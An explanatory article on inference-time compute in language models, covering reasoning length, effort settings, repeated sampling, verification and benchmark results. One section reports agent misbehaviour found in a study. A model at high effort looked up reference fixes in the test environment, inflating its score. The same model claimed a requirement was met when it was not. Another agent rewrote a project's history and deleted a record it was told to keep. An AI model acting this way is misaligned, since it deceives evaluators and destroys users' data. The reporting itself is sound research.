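# Search, Verification and Memory at Inference: How They Work, and Whether They Compound into Stronger AI

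## What inference-time compute is, and the claim made for search, verification and memory

Inference-time compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. Training compute is what the developer uses beforehand to build the model. The same model can use very different amounts of inference-time compute. A user can let it reason for longer, ask it the same question a hundred times and keep the best reply, or run a program that chooses which partial solutions it should pursue. On many problems, these methods improve the answers. Every major provider of language models relies on some form of inference-time scaling, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*. A more ambitious claim is that search, verification and stored results reinforce one another, and that together they lead to much stronger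 systems.

### How a model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The network uses the text so far to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling routine picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat on the longer text until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The network's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and they stay the same while the model generates text.

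A model chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a wrong answer on one attempt and a right one on the next. An attempt is one complete try, from prompt to final answer. Each new token also depends on all the earlier ones, so if a model writes down an intermediate result, later steps can build on it. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace, and many current models have an effort setting that lets the user control how long the trace is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists five effort levels, from "low" to "max".

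All of this has to fit into the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to a working memory. Windows are now large. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, and GPT-6 Astra has one of 1,050,000 tokens, though it can write at most 128,000 of them in one response. But a window lasts for only one piece of work. When that work ends, the model's weights are unchanged, and anything it worked out is lost unless another part of the system saves it.

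### What an answer costs

The usual estimate of the cost comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To produce one token, a network with N parameters needs roughly 2N floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of numbers), since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. An output of T tokens therefore costs about

C ≈ 2 × N × T

operations. Training costs about three times as much per token, 6N, because the network must also run backwards to work out how each parameter should change.

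Many of today's large models are mixtures of experts, networks made up of many sub-networks, only a few of which run for any one token. For these models, N has to mean the active parameters, those used for a given token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses only 16 billion for each token it writes and 8 billion for each token of the prompt it reads.

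The other correction is for attention, the operation by which a model looks back over the earlier text. Its cost grows with the length of that text. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) puts the cost of a token at position L at

2 × N(active) + 4 × layers × heads × head size × L,

where the heads are the units that carry out the looking back in each layer. In a conventional design the second term, summed over a whole trace, grows with the square of the trace's length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) treats this as a basic limit on how far longer reasoning can go, and much recent engineering has aimed at removing it. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that the company's earlier V3.2 model needed. In V4.1-Flash the cost per token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a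 million. For a model like that, the simple formula is a fair guide even to very long outputs.

In V4.1-Flash, for example, N is 16 billion, so each token takes about 32 billion operations. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of the money involved, using the price of a different model, GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens. The figures don't include reading the prompt.

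| What the model writes | Tokens | Operations | At $50 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 1,000 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | $0.05 |
| One long reasoning trace | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | $2.50 |
| 100 short attempts | 100,000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | $5 |
| 100 attempts with long traces | 5,000,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | $250 |

The largest option uses 5,000 times as many tokens as the smallest, with the same model and the same question. A hundred short attempts use only twice as many tokens as one long trace, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of compute unless their length is also known. Waiting time doesn't simply follow the token count, because a hundred attempts can run at once on different machines, while the 50,000 tokens of a single trace mostly have to be generated one after another. The five million tokens in the last row would not fit into any of the context windows mentioned above.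 Each attempt runs in its own window and cannot use what the others found unless a program copies it across.

### Three ways to spend the compute

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, complain that researchers use one name for several different procedures. They distinguish these procedures by picturing everything a model might write in reply to a prompt as a tree. The prompt is the root, each choice of a next token is a branch, and each finished attempt is a leaf. A path that stops partway is an unfinished attempt, or prefix. The procedures differ in where they add computation on this tree.

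A system can put all of its extra inference compute into one longer attempt. It lengthens or revises that attempt, for instance by blocking the end marker so that the model has to keep reasoning, or by inserting a request to criticise the work so far. This is easy to run, but if the model misreads the problem at the start, it has no other attempt to fall back on and has to find and correct the mistake within the same text.

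The compute can instead go into many complete attempts. The system samples N attempts, compares them once they are all finished, and reduces them to a single output, for example by taking a vote, running tests, or choosing the one that a second model scores highest. More attempts make it more likely that at least one is correct, but whether the user sees a correct answer depends on the selection rule.

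The system can also search over unfinished attempts. It keeps several prefixes open, scores them, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. This avoids spending computation on completing attempts that began badly, but the result depends heavily on early scores. If the search drops every prefix that leads to a correct answer, further computation on the remaining ones won't find one.

Real systems often mix these, for example by searching first and then voting on the finished results. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) divide the subject differently in *What, How, Where, and How Well?*, distinguishing parallel, sequential, hybrid and internal scaling, where "internal" refers to models trained to adjust how long they reason. Hariri and colleagues' scheme would treat such reasoning as one longer attempt, however the model was trained.

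The same authors give an exact meaning to the question of how much extra compute helps. Fix a budget B in some stated unit, such as tokens or operations. The system may do anything it likes within the budget (write tokens, extend a prefix, call a verifier) as long as the costs add up to no more than B. Let U be the score of the answer it finally returns, usually 1 if correct and 0 if not. The scaling curve is then

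G(B) = E[U(answer returned with budget B)],

where E stands for the average over the tasks and over the randomness in the sampling. Checking counts towards B just as writing does, so a method that samples little but judges at length is not cheap.

By this definition, the curve need not rise. It stays flat if the tasks are so easy that the first attempt succeeds, or so hard that no attempt does, and it can also fall. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 attempts at each of 120 competition mathematics problems from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A single attempt was correct 75.56% of the time. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the 80 attempts was correct, was 91.67%. But submitting the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, roughly the one the model was most confident in, lowered accuracy to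 65.83%. Submitting the most common answer among the same attempts gave 78.33%, so the gap between these two results comes entirely from how the answer was chosen.

### Checking answers and keeping them

A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt. It may be a program, such as a set of unit tests for code or a proof checker that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. It may also be a vote among attempts, or a second model trained to judge answers. Hariri and colleagues separate programmatic checks from learned ones because a learned score is only a stand-in for correctness. Programmatic checks can also be incomplete, so code that passes every test may still contain a bug. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is called a false accept.

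Persistent memory is information that a system writes during one task and can use in later ones, such as a file of notes or a library of code that worked. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws its key distinction between methods that change the state of the system and methods that do not. Adding an entry to memory or updating the weights changes that state, while extra sampling and checking typically leave it unchanged once the system has answered.

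Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a common way to make such a change to the weights. The model attempts a batch of problems, an automatic check marks the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, describe it as a loop of generation, assessment and training. They reserve the strict sense of the term for rewards from a check such as matching an exact answer, running unit tests or proving a theorem. Training with rewards from a model trained on human preferences, or from another language model acting as judge, falls outside that sense.

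### The claim

The claim is that search, verification and memory compound when they work together. Search finds correct answers that the model would not have given at first, and a verifier picks them out from the failures. Memory stores these answers as text that the system can consult later, or training incorporates them into the model's weights. The next search builds on them, so the same compute budget can solve problems that were previously out of reach, and the new answers are verified and kept in the same way.

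Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of programming problem once in every 100 attempts, and that tests identify the successes. Finding one takes 100 attempts on average, or $250 at the prices in the table if each attempt needs a long trace. If training on the successes raises the rate to one in ten, the next such problem costs $25 on average, and the money saved can go towards something harder. Niu and colleagues describe how extra computation can supply the verified results from which a system learns, and how learning can improve the system's use of computation, for example by teaching it when a longer search is worthwhile.

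The strong form of the claim is that the gains compound, meaning that each improvement makes the next one larger or easier to achieve. If search repeatedly adds ten points to a test score and memory adds another five, but neither increases the other's next contribution, both help but their gains don't compound. Gains compound only if what the system keeps from one round also helps with problems it has not yet solved.

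The idea is older than language models. In 1959, Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that searched a few moves ahead and stored the positions it met in play with the scores from those searches. If a later three-move search ended on a stored position, the stored score already reflected three further moves, so the program in effect saw six moves ahead and could store that new score too. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) replaced the stored scores with a neural network, which was trained on the results of search in the board game Hex and then used to guide the next search. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in a similar way from the rules alone and won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. *Scaling Scaling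 Laws with Board Games* (2021), which also used Hex, reported that compute in training and compute during play could be substituted for each other according to a simple rule. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later suggested that AI would combine the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models, The Decoder reported. The first reasoning model to attract wide attention was o1, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Its accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

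## Longer reasoning within one attempt

One way to use more compute at inference is to let a model write a longer reasoning trace. This often improves its answers, but the gains vary widely between models and tasks, and sometimes a model gets a question wrong that it would have got right with a shorter trace.

### Why written steps add computing power

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. A network with 60 layers therefore performs 60 steps in sequence to produce a token, however hard the question is. Each layer does a great deal of arithmetic in parallel, but a model that has to answer immediately is limited to those 60 sequential steps.

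Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. The model feeds each token it produces back into the first layer, so the next pass can start from a result that the last one reached. A trace of 1,000 tokens gives the same network up to 60,000 layers of computation in sequence. In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the first only through a written token.

A model that writes out its reasoning can work out whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones by going through the string and writing down, after each digit, whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. Each step is easy, and the method works for a string of any length, but a model that must answer in one pass can't use it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number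 of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve in one pass only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are the problems that logic circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, and mathematicians have known since the 1980s that the odd-or-even problem isn't one of them.

The same paper proves that if such a transformer may write T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT operations) with T gates can solve. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate, and attention looks up the earlier outputs that the gate needs. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a slightly different mathematical model of the transformer. It shows that if the number of tokens may grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary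 computer can solve in polynomial time.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a trained model will complete 10,000 steps without an error. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) cites several studies in which traces made it easier to learn some tasks that would otherwise have needed many more training examples or a much larger model.

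A network can also take more reasoning steps without writing them out. A looped model runs the same layers repeatedly on its internal state until a stopping rule ends the loop. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) tested two such models on 42,023 hard Sudoku boards. Both tended to run longer on boards with more blank cells, though the rank correlations were modest (0.36 and 0.20). Ordinary models also do some unwritten reasoning, inside the passes that produce each token. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a model learns to predict text. Newer models may therefore be able to do some steps internally that older ones had to write out.

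### How models learned to write longer traces

At first, users simply asked for the steps, with prompts such as "think step by step". Reinforcement learning then made long traces the default. OpenAI only sketched how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek described its own method openly in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in which the model writes a group of attempts at each question. Each attempt gets a reward r, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training compares it with the rest of its group:

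advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, the right ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The training step makes every token in the right attempts somewhat more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

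The first version of the model, R1-Zero, received only one other reward, for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format. Neither reward depended on the length of the reasoning. But attempts in which the model rechecked a step or tried another method were correct more often, so training reinforced them, and the average trace grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6% to more than 70% with one attempt per problem. DeepSeek had also tried tree search but abandoned it. The drawback is that models trained this way often use far more tokens than models that answer directly (*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026).

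R1-Zero's weights and the length of its traces changed together, so its results can't show how much the length itself contributes. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *s1*. They trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked problems, then kept its weights fixed while varying the length of its reasoning. Their program cuts the reasoning short by inserting the marker that ends it, which forces the model to answer. It extends the reasoning by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait", after which the model often checks what it has written. Forcing the model to continue raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. After about six forced continuations, the score levelled off and the model sometimes began to repeat itself.

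The tokens used for one long trace could instead be used for many shorter attempts. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answer directly. Both got the same total number of tokens, so the direct models could make many more attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. On MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, the two kinds of model did about equally well. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 AIME. The team could not tell whether the newer problems require longer reasoning or whether the direct models did well on the older ones because their training data contained them.

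### How effort settings work

Higher effort settings improve accuracy by using more tokens, and *Exstill* (2026) gives figures for two models. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 31.4% on Z.ai's own coding benchmark at high effort, using about 50,000 tokens per task, and 34.5% at maximum effort, using about 75,000.

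The settings look alike but work in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) collects what developers have disclosed about them. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to respond to an effort keyword in its instructions. The software running Alibaba's Qwen3 interrupts the model's reasoning when it has used up its token budget. DeepSeek trained several specialist versions of V4 with different penalties for length, then trained one model to imitate them all. During training, Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, penalised attempts that went over a token budget set for each problem. Thinking Machines Lab gave its open model Inkling a number for the desired effort during reinforcement learning and penalised it for each token.

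Most of these methods train a model to vary how much it writes. Sun and colleagues observe that they don't guarantee a higher setting will do better on any particular problem. *PetriBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about systems that change over time, found that similarly named settings from different companies often corresponded to very different numbers of tokens. Accuracy on that test rose consistently with effort, though the gains were smaller at the highest settings.

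### What a higher setting buys

A user who pays for high effort and gets a correct answer still doesn't know whether low effort would have been enough. Sun and colleagues therefore call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for something whose value a buyer can't judge even after using it. To measure that value, they ran eight models on four benchmarks, changing only the effort level. Two of the benchmarks consist of questions. AIME 2026 has 30 problems, each attempted ten times, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, each attempted four times. The other two benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and the team used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software projects. They ran each agent task only once at each effort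 level.

More reasoning effort usually meant higher accuracy on the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at extra-high on AIME, and from 81.8% to 90.0% on GPQA. The stronger GPT-5.6-sol had little room to improve on AIME because it already scored 96.7% at low effort.

The agents' results were less regular. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, and its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. All eight models lost some tasks between their lowest and highest effort levels. An overall score doesn't show these losses. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but at medium it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low.

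Much of this could be luck. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks at either of two effort levels. On average, it will solve five tasks at the lower level that it fails at the higher one, even though the extra effort did no harm. If the two levels were equally good for GPT-5.6-sol, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that single runs are noisy, and they looked for the same pattern in published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs at each level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Each of the five models still lost at least one task at every step up in effort, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 90 solved tasks at high effort to 85 at extra-high. But the loss rates were comparable to chance. The data show that a higher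 setting doesn't guarantee a better result on a single run, but not that more effort makes any given task harder to solve.

The evidence on cost is much firmer. Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so extra effort could not add a success. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though more typical figures were 2.5 times for GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 times on SWE-Bench Pro, where the average cost of a solved task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Longer traces explain only part of this increase. At extra-high effort the agent made 28.4 calls to the model per task, compared with 14.7 at low effort, and the model had to reread the task's growing history on each call. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

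Higher effort also made GPT-5.6-sol more likely to look up the answer on SWE-Bench Pro. The test environment contained each software project's history, which could include the change that solved the task. The model read this reference fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. After the team removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model's score at extra-high effort dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%. This matched its low-effort score in the corrected environment, so the apparent benefit of more effort vanished. But Kimi K3 still improved from 54.5% at low effort to 70.5% at its maximum. With 44 tasks, each of these scores has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

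Agents at higher effort also spent more of their time checking their own work, both on tasks they solved and on tasks they failed. Some of the checks were the wrong ones. On a Terminal-Bench task that involved designing DNA sequences, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest setting reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the result failed the benchmark's test for that requirement. The low-effort run passed. On another task, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at maximum effort than at its lower setting, but it also rewrote a project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep.

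Sun and colleagues asked models to choose their own effort level based on the task description, but the choices were not consistently better than random ones. It worked better to start at the lowest level and rerun the task at the highest only if an outside check rejected the result. Compared with always using the highest level, this rule's median saving across models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it was cheaper for four models and more expensive for the other four.

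The rule was also bound to solve at least as many tasks as the top level in every comparison, because the team calculated its results from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run succeeded. This gives the rule two tries at a hard task and the fixed setting only one. With two tries allowed in every case, GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.6% of DeepSWE tasks at low effort both times, at an average cost of $1.69 per task; 76.8% at low and then extra-high, at $3.80; and 79.9% at extra-high both times, at $6.04. The rule saves money, but a user who wants the most solved tasks would still do better to pay for high effort from the start. The rule also requires a way to check whether an attempt succeeded, which many users don't have.

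More recent models give a better picture of effort on hard work. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) simulated a food delivery company in New York and gave agents 210 tasks in its records, which fill 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The agents had to find fraudulent accounts, forecast costs or decide where to cut a budget, and the simulator graded the consequences. These are the average scores, out of 100, for ten of the fourteen models:

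| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | – | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |
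| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

Every GPT-6 and Claude model with several effort levels improved at each step, and some gains were large, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5's rise from 19.5 to 51.8. Scores for Gemini, Qwen and Muse Spark hardly changed above medium effort. Each task again ran only once per setting, so the small drops in the table mean little, but a 30-point gain is far too big to be noise.

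One task suggests where the gains come from. It asked which customers counted as members of a discount scheme when they received an offer. Only Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol got it right, and they did so at extra-high effort after failing at every lower level. GPT-6.1 Sol began with the dates on the membership contracts. It compared the result with the orders that had received a member's discount, found 1,057 that didn't fit, and rebuilt its answer twice until only seven mismatches were left. In this case checking helped because the agent compared its work with independent evidence. Extra-high effort did not stop GPT-6 Astra from misunderstanding the goal of another task. It did a careful statistical analysis of where to cut courier bonuses, but missed the reason the company paid them and scored zero.

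The flat scores may have a more mundane cause. Qwen 3.8 Max has a shorter context window than the other models, and all 65 runs that filled their window were Qwen's. Tomitsuka and colleagues suspect that in other long runs the goal got buried under the data the agent had collected.

### Where longer reasoning stops helping

Comparing long traces with short ones is a misleading way to measure the value of length, because models write more when they are in difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that a reasoning model uses more tokens on a problem when it gets it wrong than when it gets it right. Comparisons between models can mislead in a similar way. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and the models that wrote the most tended to score the lowest. GPT-6 Astra, the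 best of them, used 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32.0%. This doesn't mean that Kimi K3 would do better if it wrote less. Raising the effort setting on four of the models helped some and not others.

Difficulty explains part of the variation. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often a model could solve them, then compared the model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Length made almost no difference on easy questions, and accuracy on the hardest ones stayed low at any length. Length mattered much only on questions the model could solve some of the time. On those, accuracy was highest for attempts near or slightly below the average length of the correct ones, and lower for attempts that were much shorter or longer. Given Wang's result, the lower accuracy of very long attempts may partly reflect difficulty. But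 the findings for the easiest and hardest questions fit the scaling curve in the previous section, which is flat when a model always succeeds or never does.

On some tasks, models give worse answers when allowed to reason for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, presents a set of these tasks. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit, and has to say how many fruits there are. As Claude models reasoned for longer, they more often tried to use the irrelevant number. OpenAI's o-series models resisted such distractions better, but were more easily misled when a question resembled a famous problem. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With short reasoning they relied on hours of study,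 the best predictor. With longer reasoning they shifted towards plausible but less predictive features, such as sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Accuracy also fell with longer reasoning on logic puzzles with many linked clues.

The team wrote these tasks to bring out failures, so they don't show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier. The tasks do show one way the harm can happen. If a model keeps writing after it has given the obvious answer, it may have only irrelevant material left to write about.

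### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known claim of a hard limit comes from Shojaee and colleagues, who tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust exactly. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. A simulator checked every move in the model's answer. The team took 25 samples at each level of difficulty and allowed the main models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, up to 64,000 tokens.

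On the easiest puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero. The reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but shortened near the point of collapse, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The team concluded that reasoning models face a fundamental limit in how they scale with difficulty.

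Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, criticized the experiment's design. (Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) At about 10 tokens per move, a full list of moves for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed, so the largest puzzles could not be answered in the required form. Models sometimes stated that they were cutting the list short. The river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain restrictions, have no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the experiment counted these cases as failures. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

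The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and in a revised version the Apple team dropped those cases, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. Output limits explain less of the collapse, because it began at 7 or 8 disks, where a full answer takes one to three thousand tokens, which Lawsen acknowledges is well below the limit. With 8 disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Random sampling didn't cause the collapse either. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at 8 disks when the team made it always choose the most likely token, and it did slightly better with sampling on.

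An independent test supported one side on the Tower of Hanoi and the other on river crossing. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. On river crossing, with the impossible cases removed, the same model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is.

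The original claim holds only in a narrower form. The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred exact steps in text, even when they could write a correct program for the same job. This can happen without any sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves in 73% of attempts, but 255 moves in only 8%. Longer reasoning can overcome this only if the model catches mistakes faster than it makes them.

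### Long chains of logic

Tong and colleagues at Harvard tested the effect of chain length while also controlling the training. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", each with a proof that it is true or false. They trained two kinds of system from the same open models. One learned to write out the proof before giving its verdict, and the other learned to give the verdict immediately. They trained both on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements that needed longer proofs.

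The outcome depended on the type of statement. On broad sets, which contained many different statements that mostly needed fairly few steps, the models that wrote proofs usually did better, especially the larger ones. Other sets had little variety but could need very long proofs. The deepest of these was based on the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. On that set the direct models did better, by as much as 50 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters. This is surprising because, according to the theory, writing should make long chains of steps possible.

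The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes about true and false, but they often failed to finish on the deep problems, which may explain the reversal. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a Kempner Institute summary of the work, Tong and Çakar also suggest that a long trace dilutes the information the model needs for its answer. The team found a similar reversal when a small model had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. In this much simpler task, they could analyse the cause mathematically.

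The models in this experiment learned to imitate proofs generated by a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends. A model trained by reinforcement learning, like R1 or o1, can develop its own shorter routes to an answer and learn when to stop. Tong and colleagues therefore warn that their system does not fully represent such training.

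## Many attempts at the same problem

A system can also spend its compute on many separate attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

coverage of one problem = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and a 99.5% chance in 50. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 0.9, so that chance shrinks exponentially.

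### Problems of unequal difficulty

The coverage of a whole benchmark is the average of this formula over its problems. Putting the average solve rate into the formula instead overestimates coverage, sometimes by a lot. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. Its average solve rate on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, is 27%. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 1 − 0.73^10 of them, or 96%. Averaging the formula over the individual problems' solve rates gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

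Suppose, for example, that the model solves 60% of the problems 45% of the time and never solves the other 40%. The average solve rate is still 27%. Ten attempts per problem solve nearly all of the first group and none of the second, so coverage is about 60%, and further attempts add almost nothing. For a given average solve rate, any spread in difficulty lowers coverage, because repeated successes on an easy problem count only once and can't make up for failures on a hard one.

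The toy mix is too gloomy about the hard problems, since "almost never" isn't "never". Iyengar's figures come from attempts that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had collected, and in that data the model's coverage kept rising:

| Attempts per problem | If all were equally hard | Toy mix | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 96% | 60% | 61% |
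| 100 | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 60% | 98% |

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues gave models the same prompt many times, with each attempt made independently. They used five sets of problems: 128 from MATH, 128 from GSM8K (school word problems), 130 mathematics problems to prove in the formal language Lean, programming problems from CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite (300 real issues from software projects). For each problem in the first four sets, they collected 10,000 attempts from each of two Llama-3 models. On SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a full run of an agent, they collected 250 per issue.

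To estimate the coverage of k attempts from N recorded ones, of which C were right, they worked out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one right answer:

coverage at k = 1 − (N − C choose k) ÷ (N choose k).

For example, 10 recorded attempts with 2 right answers can form 120 groups of three. Of these, 56 contain no right answer, so the estimated chance of at least one right answer in three attempts is 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 49%, and this method underestimates the chance on average.

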